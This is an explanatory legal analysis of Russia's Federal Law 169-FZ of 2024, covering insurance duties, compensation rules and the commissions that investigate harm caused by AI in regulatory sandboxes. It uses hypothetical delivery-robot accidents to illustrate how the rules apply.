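# Russia's 2024 rules on harm caused by AI in regulatory sandboxes (Federal Law 169-FZ)

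## Russia's sandbox law and its amendment in 2024

Federal Law No. 169-FZ of 8 July 2024 amended Russia's 2020 law on regulatory sandboxes, Law No. 258-FZ, with effect from 5 January 2025. Regulatory sandboxes are temporary special rules that let named organisations test a new technology while exempt from certain parts of ordinary law. The amendment required every sandbox's programme to include liability insurance, which pays for harm the insured person is legally bound to compensate. It also provided for a commission to investigate when a solution built with artificial intelligence harms someone during a test. Several other provisions make sandboxes quicker to open and easier to prolong.

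The official Russian name for a sandbox is "experimental legal regime in the sphere of digital innovation". The main law on these regimes is *Об экспериментальных правовых режимах в сфере цифровых инноваций в Российской Федерации* (Государственная Дума, 2020), or Law 258-FZ. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted it on 22 July 2020, and the Federation Council, the upper house, approved it two days later. Russia has other legal grounds for such experiments. Ефремов (2024), in *Перспективы развития экспериментального правового регулирования в сфере цифровых и технологических инноваций*, points to a second federal law, No. 123-FZ of April 2020, and to several dozen government resolutions that launched their own experiments. Law 169-FZ amended only Law 258-FZ.

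### Who takes part in a sandbox and who runs it

Law 258-FZ allows sandboxes in eight fields: medicine, transport, agriculture, the financial market, distance selling, construction, public services and industry. The government can add more. Anyone proposing a sandbox must show that existing requirements or prohibitions make the innovation impossible or much harder to introduce. The proposal must also include a reasoned assessment of the risks to life, health and property, and measures to reduce them. Sandboxes cannot cover certain matters, including state secrets, the security of critical information infrastructure, and goods or services that the law restricts or bans.

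The organisation that carries out the test, called the *subject*, can be a company, a sole trader or a public body. Foreign companies cannot become subjects, nor can Russian companies that are in bankruptcy proceedings or in which firms from listed offshore jurisdictions hold half or more of the capital.

The term *participant* covers subjects and anyone who enters into legal relations with a subject under the sandbox. In a driverless taxi service, for instance, the operator would be the subject, and a passenger who orders a ride would be a participant but not a subject. The difference matters because the insurance terms required by the 2024 amendments concern participants that are companies or sole traders.

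Each sandbox has a *programme*, which the government approves by resolution (in finance the Bank of Russia approves it). The programme fixes the duration, the territory and the list of subjects. Above all it identifies the provisions of ordinary law that will not apply, and any special requirements that take their place. It must also contain the following:

- an assessment of the risks of harm, and the safety measures that subjects are bound to take;
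- the grounds for suspending a subject, and the criteria for a breach and for a gross breach;
- the body that supervises the test, and how it carries out inspections;
- the ways in which a subject will inform people that special rules are in force.

A programme can exclude or alter a provision of a federal law only where that law expressly allows it. The sandbox law could therefore have little effect in many fields until parliament amended the other statutes to allow such changes. In July 2021 parliament passed a companion act to do this, No. 331-FZ, Государственная Дума's *О внесении изменений в отдельные законодательные акты Российской Федерации* (2021).

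Two kinds of public body oversee the sandboxes. The *regulator* is the federal body that makes policy and rules in the field where the sandbox operates. It gives an opinion on each proposal, handles applications from organisations that want to join later, and monitors the test. The *authorised body*, the Ministry of Economic Development, is responsible for sandboxes in general. It screens proposals, passes them to the government, keeps the public register and decides whether to suspend or end a subject's status. In finance, the Bank of Russia has both roles.

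A suspension lasts until the subject has corrected the breaches. The ministry can end the subject's status after more than two breaches of the programme in a year, or more than one gross breach. The subject can challenge either decision in court. The ministry had these powers before 2024, but the amendments added a commission's findings on AI harm as a possible ground for suspension.

Government Resolution No. 2495 of 29 December 2022 set up a sandbox for transport services that use highly automated vehicles in certain Russian regions. Resolution No. 1164 of 18 July 2023 set up another for medicine, mainly to expand remote consultations and remote monitoring of patients' health, according to Баттахов and Овчинникова (2024), in *Страхование гражданской ответственности за причинение вреда при внедрении искусственного интеллекта*.

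### Why exemptions put third parties at risk

An ordinary safety rule protects everyone near an activity, including people who have never heard of it. When a programme suspends the rule, they all lose that protection, while the subject is the first to benefit from the test. Баттахов and Овчинникова argue that a sandbox is always an exception to the general rules and so can lead to violations of the rights and legitimate interests of third parties. Хурматуллина (2024), in *Конституционно-правовые основы экспериментальных правовых режимов в сфере здравоохранения*, similarly argues that sandboxes affect how people exercise and protect their human rights.

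Law 258-FZ deals with part of this problem through consent. Before a person enters into relations with a subject, the subject must explain that a sandbox exists and how its rules differ from the ordinary ones. If the person then goes ahead, the law treats this as agreement to the special rules. The passenger in the driverless taxi has therefore agreed to them, at least formally, but the pedestrian crossing in front of it has not.

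The law provides notice for people like the pedestrian. A subject whose work may affect outsiders must disclose its status when it makes contracts or takes other legal steps, label the goods it makes under the sandbox, and post information at the entrances to the territory and to the premises it uses. Notice is much weaker than consent, because someone who lives in the district can read the sign and still have no practical way to decline.

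The law also forbids sandboxes to restrict constitutional rights and calls for as few departures from ordinary rules as possible. The government can close a sandbox early if the test reveals unforeseen risks of harm that the subject cannot remove. These safeguards do not compensate people who have already been harmed.

Under the original law, whoever caused harm to life, health or property in a sandbox had to pay compensation under civil law, even if the subject had acted lawfully. A programme could require a subject to insure its liability, but did not have to. A victim might therefore have a valid claim against a small company that could not pay it. The 2024 act required programmes to include terms on insurance.

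### From bill to law

The Russian government sponsored the amendments, which went through parliament as bill No. 512628-8. *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, gives a timeline that begins on 15 December 2023 and dates the Duma's passage of the bill to 19 June 2024. *Law on insurance of risks from the AI technology use adopted*, in which lifeinsurance.kz relays a report by the Russian news agency TASS, names the government as the sponsor and describes the Duma's vote as the third reading, the last that a bill needs there.

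The tracker then lists the bill as adopted on 3 July. This most likely refers to the Federation Council's approval, since the date falls between the Duma's vote and the date of the act. Both summer dates may be wrong, because the same timeline is off by a day on the act's entry into force. The heading of a Russian federal law records when each chamber voted and is the better source for legal purposes.

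The president signed the act on 8 July 2024, and Garant's *Monitoring of the Federal Legislation dated 9.07.2024* (2024) lists it under that date as Federal Law No. 169-FZ. The state's official legal portal published it the same day, under No. 0001202407080020.

Zuykov's *AI News Digest* (2024), by a Russian law firm, gives the government's overall purpose as reducing the risks of using AI. It breaks this down into widening the range of people responsible for harm in a sandbox, giving access to information about who they are, keeping records of the AI technologies involved, and creating the conditions for liability insurance. Digital Policy Alert adds a second purpose, making the development of digital innovations more efficient. The two purposes are reasonably compatible, because if the state means to admit more tests, and to admit them faster, it has more reason to settle beforehand who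 will pay for any harm.

Parliament delayed the act's effect until 180 days had passed after official publication, rather than the ten days that apply when a Russian federal law sets no other date. The act was published on 8 July 2024, so the waiting period ran from 9 July to 4 January 2025, and the act took effect on 5 January. Zuykov and an official summary, *Предусмотрено страхование рисков при реализации экспериментального правового режима*, both give this date. The tracker's date of 4 January is the last day of the waiting period.

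The delay also gave subjects time to take out the newly required insurance and gave ministries time to write secondary rules. By August 2024, the Ministry of Economic Development had drafted one set of these rules, on a new yearly report, according to Ефремов.

### The act's other changes

ИЦ НТИ Автонет's *Дайджест новостей нормативного правового регулирования рынка Автонет* (2024), a digest by a transport technology centre at Moscow Polytechnic University, reports that the act cut the minimum time for reviewing and establishing a sandbox from 90 working days to 50. Four steps in the old procedure had time limits totalling 85 working days. The ministry had 15 days to check a proposal. The regulator and an organisation representing business then had 25 days to give their opinions, as did the regional executive if the sandbox was in a single region. The ministry had up to 15 more days to form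 its own opinion, and the government, or a coordinating body if the opinions conflicted, had a further 30.

The act also dropped the clean-record requirement for the head of an organisation that proposes a sandbox. Under the old rule, a sole trader with a criminal record could not propose one, and neither could a company if its chief executive or any member of its board had a record. The same conditions applied to organisations that wanted to join a sandbox already under way.

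The 2024 act changed extensions more substantially. A sandbox could originally run for no more than three years. After an evaluation at the end, the government could add one year for subjects that had carried out the programme. It could also alter a sandbox's conditions midway, in narrow circumstances, but only if the total stayed within the three-year limit, so a test could not get both different rules and more time. The 2024 act allows extensions of up to three years together with a change of conditions. For a developer of automated vehicles, this is probably more useful than the quicker review, because evidence about rare accidents takes a long time to collect. It also means people nearby may live with the exemptions for longer.

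Programmes must now set out how intellectual property created in a sandbox may be used. According to lifeinsurance.kz, the public register of sandboxes will list any of this intellectual property that involves AI, along with the owners of the rights. The government must also send both chambers of parliament a yearly report on what happens in the sandboxes.

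## Who must insure, and who pays the victim

Liability insurance covers only what the insured person owes, so a sandbox policy pays nothing to a victim who has no claim against that person. Law 169-FZ mostly changed the insurance rules. The Civil Code still largely determines who owes compensation, as it does outside sandboxes.

### Whom the insurance duty covers

According to the official summary of the act, sandbox programmes must now provide for insurance covering harm to the life, health or property of other people while the sandbox is running. The act expressly includes harm from AI-based solutions, but the duty also covers harm from other causes. For example, if a badly fitted wheel comes off a delivery robot and hits a cyclist, the duty covers the harm even though the software worked correctly. It does not cover damage to the robot itself, because the robot belongs to the operator.

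Garant's *Procedure for the Work of the Commission for Reviewing Cases of Harm* (2025) describes this insurance as mandatory, and Zuykov likewise writes that companies and sole traders will have to insure. The act imposes this duty indirectly. It determines what a programme must contain, and the programme binds its participants. Each programme also states how much cover its participants must buy.

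The duty is wide because it refers to "participants". If a restaurant hands its meals to a robot operator for delivery, the operator is the subject, and the restaurant is a participant because it has a contract with the operator. Since the restaurant is also a company, on a literal reading the programme must deal with insurance of the restaurant's liability, even though the restaurant neither owns nor controls the robot.

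This is probably less of a burden than it sounds, because the Civil Code lets one person insure another's liability. A programme could have the operator buy a single policy that also names the restaurant. The customer who ordered the meal is also a participant, but is a private individual and has nothing to insure. The firm that sold the operator its robots a year before the sandbox opened may not be a participant, even if a defect in the robots causes the accident, because its contract did not arise within the sandbox.

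Public bodies can be subjects in the field of public services, but Law 258-FZ lists them separately from legal entities and sole traders, and the insurance wording mentions only those two. A city administration that tests an AI system as a subject therefore seems to have no duty to insure. Many Russian public bodies are legal entities, so the duty could arguably still cover them, though the separate listing weakens that argument without ruling it out. The gap matters less to a victim than it would with a start-up, because a public body is unlikely to run out of money to pay.

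### Who owes compensation

Law 258-FZ originally required compensation under civil law even for a subject's lawful acts. Zuykov's summary of the amended text refers instead to a participant's lawful acts, and participants are a wider class than subjects.

Under the general rule in Article 1064 of the Civil Code, a person who causes harm must compensate it in full unless they prove they were not at fault. The victim must prove the harm and its cause. Article 1064 also requires compensation for lawfully caused harm, but only where a statute provides for it, as Law 258-FZ does. An operator therefore cannot use full compliance with its programme as a defence.

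It is less clear whether the operator could avoid liability by proving that it took all reasonable care. Law 258-FZ refers to the Civil Code, which by default requires fault for liability. But a duty to pay for harm caused by lawful acts would mean little if careful conduct were always an excuse, so the stricter reading, that the operator is liable even without fault, seems better.

For many physical machines the point may not matter, because Article 1079 imposes liability without fault for "sources of increased danger". Its open list of examples includes vehicles, machinery, explosives and construction work. Whoever lawfully possesses the source, such as its owner or a firm that leases it, must pay unless force majeure caused the harm or the victim intended it. A court can reduce the award if the victim was grossly negligent.

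In 2010 the plenum of Russia's Supreme Court interpreted Article 1079 to cover any activity that is more likely to cause harm because people cannot fully control it. That description fits autonomous machines fairly well, and a driverless car would be covered anyway as a vehicle. A court would have to decide whether the article covers a small, slow robot on the pavement, and it would be even harder to argue that it covers a program that only gives medical advice. Суханов (2026), in *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте и гражданско-правовые проблемы цифровизации*, argues that the law should recognise AI technologies as sources of increased danger, which implies that Article 1079 does not already clearly cover all of them. He also criticises a draft AI law for basing liability on fault.

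Under Article 1095, the manufacturer or seller of a defective product, or the provider of defective work or services, is liable even if not at fault, and the victim need not have had a contract with them. The article applies only to goods, work or services acquired for consumer purposes, which excludes much of what companies buy for use in a sandbox.

### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

Suppose a company runs delivery robots as the subject of a sandbox. One of them knocks down a pedestrian on a crossing, whose medical costs and lost earnings come to 5 million roubles. The company's liability policy has a limit of 3 million.

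If a court treats the robot as a source of increased danger, the operator owes the full 5 million roubles without proof of fault. The insurer pays 3 million of this. Under Article 1072, a person whose insurance does not cover the whole loss pays the difference, so the operator owes the other 2 million from its own funds. If the operator has no assets, the pedestrian cannot collect that 2 million, even though the claim is valid.

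If an error in a separate developer's navigation software caused the harm instead, the operator still owes the pedestrian compensation under Article 1079, but after paying, it can try to recover the money from the developer. The pedestrian could also sue the developer directly under Article 1064. Article 1095 is a weaker basis, because the operator acquired the robot for its business. The pedestrian could arguably reply that the defective thing was the delivery service, which a consumer had ordered, but this is a strained reading of the article.

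If the court instead applies Article 1064 to the operator, and the operator disproves fault, the developer may be the only person liable. The operator's policy then pays nothing unless it also names the developer. The table shows the outcome in several variants, before any claims between the operator and the developer.

| Finding | Insurer pays | Operator pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
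| Operator liable for the whole loss | 3 million | 2 million | 0 |
| Operator liable, but the court cuts the award to 4 million for the pedestrian's gross negligence | 3 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Operator liable, but the policy excludes software errors | 0 | 5 million | 0 |
| Only the developer liable, and the policy covers only the operator | 0 | 0 | 5 million |

The pedestrian may not be able to claim the 3 million directly from the insurer. Under Article 931 of the Civil Code, on insurance of liability for harm, every such policy counts as made for the benefit of the people who may suffer the harm, whatever the contract says. But they can claim directly against the insurer only if the insurance is compulsory, or if another law or the policy itself allows it. Otherwise, the pedestrian has to pursue the operator and rely on it to call on its insurer, which is a serious drawback if the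 operator is insolvent or uncooperative. The pedestrian's position therefore depends on whether sandbox insurance is "compulsory" in the Civil Code's sense, which is less certain than Garant's description suggests.

### Are the insurance terms in the right place?

Баттахов and Овчинникова, writing before the insurance rules took effect, object that the act leaves the main terms to each programme. The act does not define the insured events in detail, the insured sum or the payment procedure. They argue that because participants must insure, the legislation should set the terms that determine how good the cover is.

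The Civil Code strengthens this objection. Article 935 allows a statute to require people to insure their liability for harm to others. Article 936 requires a statute to determine what they must insure, against which risks, and for what minimum sum. Law 169-FZ arguably covers the first two, at least in broad terms, because it identifies whose liability must be insured and for what kinds of harm. But it leaves the minimum sum to the programme, which is not a statute.

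Russia has handled insurance differently for other dangerous activities. Owners of hazardous facilities insure under a separate statute, Law No. 225-FZ of 2010, which sets the insured sums for different classes of facility. The 1992 law on the insurance business also calls for a separate federal statute for each type of compulsory insurance. Its overlap with the Civil Code is an old problem. *Концепция развития положений части второй ГК РФ о договоре страхования* (2020), a reform plan from the presidential council on civil legislation, attributes the many-layered system largely to historical circumstances.

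An insurer could therefore plausibly argue that no statute set a minimum sum, so this is not compulsory insurance and Article 931 gives the pedestrian no direct claim. The pedestrian could answer that the duty to insure comes from a federal law, and that victims should not lose the protection parliament meant to give them just because it named no figure. The insurer's argument seems closer to the text of the Code, though the pedestrian's seems to fit the purpose of the act better. A programme could avoid the dispute by requiring every policy to give victims a direct claim against the insurer.

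The same uncertainty affects Article 937, under which a person who fails to take out compulsory insurance owes the victim what the insurer would have paid. This adds little where the uninsured operator is already liable for the whole loss. It also works badly without a minimum insured sum, because nobody can then calculate what the insurer would have paid.

There is still a reasonable case for setting terms separately for each programme. A driverless lorry can kill several people at once, while each remote medical consultation puts one patient at risk. A single sum set by statute would probably be too low for the lorry or too expensive for a small medical firm. Each programme's risk assessment is a sensible starting point for choosing a limit, and the government can revise a resolution more easily than parliament can amend a statute.

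The weakness of this approach is that the companies proposing a sandbox help shape its terms, and they benefit from cheap insurance. A low statutory minimum for cover, which programmes could raise, would solve most of this problem and also satisfy Article 936.

Баттахов and Овчинникова also complain that the law does not clearly identify who is liable. Different specialists work on different stages of AI development, and a policy helps only if it covers whoever turns out to be responsible. They suggest a participant could insure in favour of the developer, whom they call the beneficiary. Under Article 931, the beneficiary is the victim, and the developer would be a second insured person whom the policy must name. With that correction, their point is good, as the last row of the table illustrates.

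It is strongest for software. Someone harmed by a robot or a car can claim against whoever possesses the machine under Article 1079. If a diagnostic program causes the harm, the hospital may blame the developer, who may blame the data supplier, so the victim has no equally clear party to claim against. The records that the act requires about responsible persons should help victims find the firms involved, but they won't establish which of them is liable.

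Their remaining objection is that the act leaves environmental damage out of both the compensation rule and the insurance. If an agricultural drone spills pesticide into a river and kills a fish farm's stock, the insurance should cover the farmer's loss as property damage, but it does not cover the damage to the river itself. The operator is still liable for that damage, because Russia's law on environmental protection already obliges polluters to compensate it in full, but a small operator without insurance for it may be unable to pay.

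### What programmes require in practice

The Ministry of Economic Development's undated draft programme for driverless transport would require each subject of the sandbox to insure its liability to third parties for at least 10 million roubles per vehicle, and to keep the insurance in force for as long as the sandbox runs. The ministry prepared the draft after a proposal from Sber Automotive Technologies and other firms. It appears to be an early version of the transport sandbox that the government set up in December 2022.

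To enforce this, the draft requires a subject to give a copy of its proof of insurance to the laboratory that assesses the vehicle, and the vehicle cannot go on the road without the laboratory's certificate. The draft also suspends a few provisions of the law on compulsory motor insurance for vehicles with nobody at the wheel, mostly those on accident paperwork and checks that assume there is a driver. It keeps the basic duty to hold ordinary motor insurance, so the 10 million appears to come on top of the normal cover.

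With a limit of 10 million, the insurer in the robot example would pay the pedestrian's whole loss. If a driverless vehicle injured four people equally badly, the losses would total 20 million, and the operator would have to pay half. The insurance clauses do not specify whether the 10 million applies to each accident or to all accidents in the policy period. If it applies to all of them, a payout for one crash would leave less cover for later ones.

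The Bank of Russia has taken a much looser approach. Its *Рекомендуемый образец проекта программы экспериментального правового режима*, a template for sandboxes in finance, has a chapter on liability insurance whose title closely follows the wording of the 2024 amendment, but the chapter specifies no sum. If no special provisions are needed, the drafters may insert a clause saying so. This could be seen as reducing a mandatory term to a formality.

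The loose insurance clause is much easier to justify in finance than it would be in a transport or medical programme, because financial software rarely injures anyone. When it loses a client's money, the client can usually sue for breach of contract, whereas Article 931 covers liability for harm outside contracts. The required insurance may therefore have few claims to cover.

### Whether insurers will sell the cover

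Russia had no real market in AI insurance as of October 2026, according to Vedomosti's *На свой страх и риск* (2026). The newspaper reports that Russian insurers include AI risks in cyber insurance, while policies with limits of hundreds of millions of dollars are already appearing abroad.

Cyber insurance is a poor fit for most sandbox accidents. It protects businesses against hacking, viruses, technical failures and similar risks to their data and computer systems, and may not pay for a pedestrian's broken leg. The Russian market for it is also small. Kommersant's *Цифровая независимость* (2026) collects forecasts from several insurance brokers, who expect premiums of 600 million to 1.2 billion roubles for the year, though the most optimistic estimate of the market is 5 billion. It reports that including AI risks in these policies is under active discussion, which suggests that existing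 cover is often implicit and that insurers might dispute it.

Even without a special market for AI insurance, sandbox operators can buy ordinary liability policies. Such a policy can cover injuries from a robot without mentioning AI, as long as the insurer has not excluded software errors. Insurers may add such exclusions as they examine the risk more closely. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers pulling back from AI in the United States, where he thinks policymakers need to intervene to build a robust market. Large specialist policies can still be available during such a retreat, but they are of little use to a small firm that relies on its general liability cover.

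Insurers have good reason to be wary. They can pool risks cheaply when one client's accident doesn't make another's more likely. Kommersant's *Убытки от ошибок ИИ могут превысить возможности страхового рынка* (November 2026) reported on an insurers' study of the opposite case, in which different AI services make similar mistakes because they share models or data. The resulting losses could exceed what the insurance market can pay.

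The draft transport programme has the same problem on a smaller scale. It lets a laboratory approve up to 150 identically modified vehicles as one batch after testing one picked at random. At 10 million roubles per vehicle, a full batch would have 1.5 billion roubles of cover, and a bad software update could affect all the vehicles on the same day.

An operator also cannot count on the law to make an insurer accept the risk, because Article 927 of the Civil Code lets insurers refuse the terms a customer proposes even where insurance is compulsory. If no insurer will write the policy a programme requires, the operator cannot meet the programme's terms, and the government has to choose between keeping the operator out of the sandbox and accepting weaker cover for the people nearby.

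## How a commission investigates harm caused by AI

Law 258-FZ originally had no procedure for investigating accidents in sandboxes. The 2024 act created one for accidents involving AI. An implementing order sets out how the regulator forms a commission, how the commission considers a case and prepares its conclusion, and what form the conclusion takes. Garant reported the order on 4 February 2025, a month after the act took effect, but did not give the order's issuer, number or date.

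### What triggers an investigation

The regulator must form a commission if, while a sandbox is running, the use of an AI-based solution harms someone's life, health or property, or a company's property. This duty is narrower than the insurance duty. For example, the regulator need not form a commission when a delivery robot's loose wheel injures a cyclist.

According to Garant, there is no minimum amount of harm, so even a dented car door should count. Near misses do not count, although a robot that crosses on a red light and hits nobody may reveal as much about its software as a collision would. A leak of patients' records from a medical sandbox also does not count unless it leads to one of the listed kinds of harm.

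The duty to form a commission arises only if AI caused the harm, which is somewhat circular because often nobody knows whether it did until someone has investigated. The most workable reading is that the regulator must form a commission whenever AI plausibly contributed, and the commission can then find that it did not. A stricter reading would let the regulator decide alone whether AI caused the harm, and so avoid an investigation that might embarrass it.

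The regulator can learn of an accident in several ways. Under Law 258-FZ, the regulator, the Ministry of Economic Development and an organisation representing business monitor the sandbox, and the supervisory body inspects it. People whose rights a sandbox has violated can complain to the subject, which must consider the complaint. These rules do not require the subject to report an accident by a fixed time, and neither Garant nor Zuykov mentions such a duty. A programme could usefully impose one, because a robot may overwrite its recordings within days.

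Anyone whose rights a sandbox affects can challenge the regulator's inaction under Law 258-FZ. If the regulator did not set up a commission, the pedestrian whom the delivery robot knocked down could therefore go to court to demand one.

### Members, deadlines and votes

The regulator depends on the field. It would probably be the Ministry of Transport for the delivery robot, since the law groups transport with logistics services, and the Ministry of Health for a diagnostic program. According to Zuykov, the commission may include other interested parties besides the regulator's representatives, such as people from business and expert organisations. The regulator can therefore appoint an outside specialist in machine vision, but apparently does not have to.

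"Interested parties" could also include the insurer, the developer or the victim, but the phrase doesn't entitle any of them to a seat on the commission. By contrast, Russia's Labour Code allows a person injured at work to take part in the investigation, and the commission investigating an accident at a hazardous industrial facility includes a representative of the insurer.

Deadlines and voting rules belong in the order, but Garant's short report does not describe them. For comparison, the Labour Code requires an accident commission to have an odd number of members, which makes a tied vote less likely, and allows three days to investigate a minor injury and 15 for a serious one. Three days would be too short for many AI accidents, because specialists may need weeks to test the software. But without a deadline, the same software could stay in use for months during the investigation.

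### What the commission must find out

Zuykov and Баттахов and Овчинникова describe the commission's questions in similar terms. It has to consider:

- the nature and extent of the harm;
- the circumstances that may have caused it, including technical failures and mistakes in developing or introducing the AI;
- whether anyone needs to take measures to prevent similar harm.

Баттахов and Овчинникова refer to circumstances that were a "possible" cause of harm, so a commission apparently does not have to settle on a single explanation. They expect causation to be hard to establish because researchers, lawmakers and those who apply the law do not fully know the features of harm caused by AI.

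This seems too pessimistic about machines that record what they do. In the robot's case, the commission could start with the recordings from the crossing. If the cameras captured the pedestrian clearly but the software didn't detect a person, engineers can run the same recording through the same version of the software to see whether it fails again. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the light or the colour of the pedestrian's coat, until the software detects a person. If the software did detect a person and sent the command to brake, the engineers would examine the brakes and the road surface, and the commission might find that AI did not cause the accident.

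It is more doubtful that a commission can establish why the software failed. Tests can show that a neural network misses people in dark coats without showing what in its training caused this. The pedestrian can claim compensation without that explanation, but the commission may need it to recommend a better fix than lowering the vehicle's speed. Harm involving medical software is even harder to trace to the program, because the patient was already ill and the doctor might have made the same mistake without its advice.

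To do any of this, the commission needs the recordings and the software, but it does not have a criminal investigator's powers of search and seizure. It can use what the regulator has learned from monitoring and ask the supervisory body for its inspection results. The subject has a strong reason to cooperate because it could lose its status, but a developer outside the sandbox has much less reason to. A programme could address this by requiring subjects to preserve recordings after an accident and to write similar duties into their contracts with suppliers. Street recordings also raise privacy problems because they show many bystanders, and Law 258-FZ keeps the ordinary rules on personal data and confidential information in force when participants exchange information.

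### Records of AI systems and responsible persons

One aim of the 2024 act was to keep records of AI technologies, and Digital Policy Alert describes mechanisms for tracking and identifying those responsible for AI-related incidents. The public register's new entries on AI-related intellectual property provide part of this information. Law 258-FZ already required each subject to keep a register of everyone who enters into legal relations with it under the sandbox, and the ministry decides how outsiders can access that register.

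After the robot accident, the commission could use the public register to find the company that owns the rights to the navigation software. The operator's register should list the restaurant that hired the robot, but it would not list the pedestrian, who had no dealings with the operator before the accident.

Knowing who owns the software is not enough for the commission to trace an error to a decision. The owner may have licensed the software to a firm that then retrained it, or the operator may have been slow to install an update. The commission also needs dated records of which version ran on the robot, who changed it and who approved it for use on the street. A register of rights holders would not normally contain these details, so programmes should require subjects to record them.

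### Suspension and loss of status

The ministry may suspend a subject based on the commission's conclusion, but it does not have to. If the commission finds, for example, that a pedestrian ran out in front of a well-designed robot, the ministry has little reason to act.

Each programme sets the periods for suspension, but the general rule is that a suspension lasts until the subject has corrected its breaches. This rule doesn't fit cases where a robot injures someone even though its operator followed the programme. The operator has no breach to correct, yet the ministry can apparently still suspend it based on the commission's conclusion. Programmes could solve this by ending the suspension once the subject has carried out the preventive measures in the conclusion, such as installing new braking software and passing a repeat test.

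A suspended operator loses its exemptions, so it must stop any activity that ordinary law forbids. Its time in the sandbox probably keeps running, because the article of Law 258-FZ on suspending a single subject has no rule pausing it, unlike the rules for when the government suspends a whole sandbox, which it can do for up to three months. The operator cannot avoid the suspension by transferring its rights to an affiliated company, because the law forbids such transfers.

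If the ministry suspends one operator, others can still use the same software. To stop them all, the ministry would need grounds to suspend each one, or the government would have to suspend the whole sandbox, if the programme allows this after an accident.

A subject will rarely lose its status altogether over a single accident, and one gross breach is not enough by itself. A programme can add stricter grounds for removal, and the ministry can also remove a subject that knowingly gave false information to obtain its status. Bankruptcy is another ground, so a large uninsured compensation award could end a test that the ministry had allowed to continue.

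A company that challenges a suspension or termination must normally go to a commercial court within three months. The ministry must prove the facts behind its decision, and the court can put the suspension on hold while it hears the case. The operator could dispute the commission's findings in these proceedings. Challenging the commission's conclusion separately would probably be harder, because courts generally review decisions that themselves affect someone's rights, and a conclusion affects the operator's status only if the ministry acts on it.

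### Courts, insurers and criminal investigators

The commission's conclusion does not decide who owes compensation. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, no evidence is binding in advance, so a judge would weigh the conclusion with the other evidence and could order a separate expert examination. The conclusion could still greatly help the pedestrian, who has to prove that the robot caused the injury and probably cannot afford to test navigation software. It would help less if it listed the robot's software as one of several possible causes.

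The operator might also rely on the commission's conclusion. If the court applies the fault-based rule in Article 1064 of the Civil Code, findings that the operator took proper care would support its defence. Under Article 1079, care is no defence, but the operator could use findings about faulty software to recover from the developer what it paid in damages. The developer could fairly ask the court to give those findings less weight if the commission had never heard its side.

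The insurer only has to work out what the policy covers and how much to pay. It needs medical bills and proof of lost earnings, which the commission may never examine. It can accept the commission's account of the accident or hire its own experts. The operator should not wait for the commission's conclusion before contacting the insurer, because Article 961 of the Civil Code requires prompt notice and the operator can lose the payout if it gives notice late.

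Some findings could also jeopardize the operator's insurance payment. If the policy excludes software errors, the insurer could use a finding that the software failed to refuse payment. A finding that the operator was careless is less risky in an injury case, because Article 963 requires the insurer to pay even when the person responsible for the injury was at fault.

Russian law does not make companies criminally liable, so criminal inquiries concern individuals. To bring a case of negligent injury over the robot, an investigator would have to show that a particular engineer or manager was careless and that this caused grave harm. The investigator could use the commission's conclusion as a document in the case and search the sandbox records for the people involved, but would normally order a separate expert examination.

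A parallel criminal inquiry could slow the commission, because investigators can seize the robot and its recordings, and engineers who fear prosecution have good reason to tell the commission as little as possible. Unlike a commission's conclusion, a final conviction binds a civil court on what the convicted person did.

### Independence and publication

If the robot hit the pedestrian because the programme allowed too high a speed, the regulator's officials may have accepted that speed when they gave their opinion on the proposal. They would then investigate their own mistake through a commission whose members they had chosen. The conflict is worse in public services, where Law 258-FZ allows the regulator itself to propose a sandbox. In finance, the Bank of Russia would both form the commission and decide on suspension.

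In other fields, the ministry decides separately whether to suspend, which is a partial check, although the ministry also assessed the original proposal. Civil aviation is stricter. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international standards for investigating air accidents, requires investigators to be independent of the aviation authorities and limits the purpose of an investigation to preventing accidents, not assigning blame. A sandbox commission has no comparable separation from the regulator, and its findings can lead to the subject losing its status.

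A permanent independent agency would be expensive if sandbox accidents are rare, and the regulator already knows the test. But requiring most of the commission's members to be outsiders would cost little and make the commission more likely to find against the regulator when the evidence supports it.

The law probably does not require anyone to publish a commission's findings. Law 258-FZ makes transparency a principle of every sandbox, but before the 2024 amendments, the items it required the ministry to post online were legal acts, the progress of proposals and the register of sandboxes. The official summary of the amendments mentions no duty to publish a commission's findings, though the new yearly report to parliament might describe some accidents.

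The pedestrian could request the conclusion under Russia's 2009 law on access to information about the work of public bodies. If the regulator refused, the court hearing the compensation claim could order it to produce the conclusion. The operator might object that parts are commercially confidential, but the law on trade secrets does not let companies conceal dangers to public safety. Another company whose robots run the same software could also request the conclusion, but only if it had heard about the accident.

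## How the rules are applied, and what governs AI harm elsewhere

Russia had 19 sandboxes in 2025, one of which finished. More than 250 companies and sole traders were testing technologies in them, and over 250,000 members of the public had taken part, for instance by riding in a driverless taxi or using telemedicine. These figures come from the yearly report that the 2024 act introduced, as covered in Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Комитет Совфеда рассмотрел доклад о реализации экспериментальных правовых режимов* (2026). Maxim Kolesnikov, first deputy minister of economic development, presented the report to a Federation Council committee in July 2026.

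The legal news agency RAPSI, in *Эксперименты с цифровыми инновациями разрешат без правового барьера* (2026), counts 11 sandboxes for unmanned aircraft, four for automated ground vehicles, two in medicine and two in public services. None is in finance, so the Bank of Russia's template, which has a very loose insurance clause, apparently hasn't applied to any sandbox.

RAPSI also breaks down the subjects into 201 legal entities, 23 sole traders and two public authorities. Its total of 226 is below the ministry's 250, and its figure for members of the public, 150,000, is also lower than the ministry's, so its numbers are probably older. With only two public authorities listed, the doubt about whether public bodies must insure seems to affect very few subjects. The breakdown does not show how many other participants, such as the restaurant that hires a delivery robot, need insurance.

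These counts also do not show how many programmes have insurance terms that meet the 2024 act. The government approved some programmes well before January 2025, including the 2022 programme for automated vehicles. It has since extended six of the seven programmes that were nearing their end, according to RAPSI, and each extension was a convenient time to add the terms.

### Has anyone been harmed?

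The article in Parlamentskaya Gazeta mentions no accidents, commissions, suspensions or insurance payouts. This is weak evidence that there were none, or that the authorities have published nothing about them, because the article is a short account of one committee meeting. The full report may go into more detail, and a ministry or court could have published information elsewhere.

A year of testing probably caused some minor harm, such as a scraped bumper, because driverless taxis work in ordinary traffic, although many of the 250,000 people may have done only low-risk things like talking to a doctor by video. The duty to form a commission applies however small the damage. If regulators formed no commissions, they may have read the duty narrowly and treated small collisions as ordinary traffic accidents.

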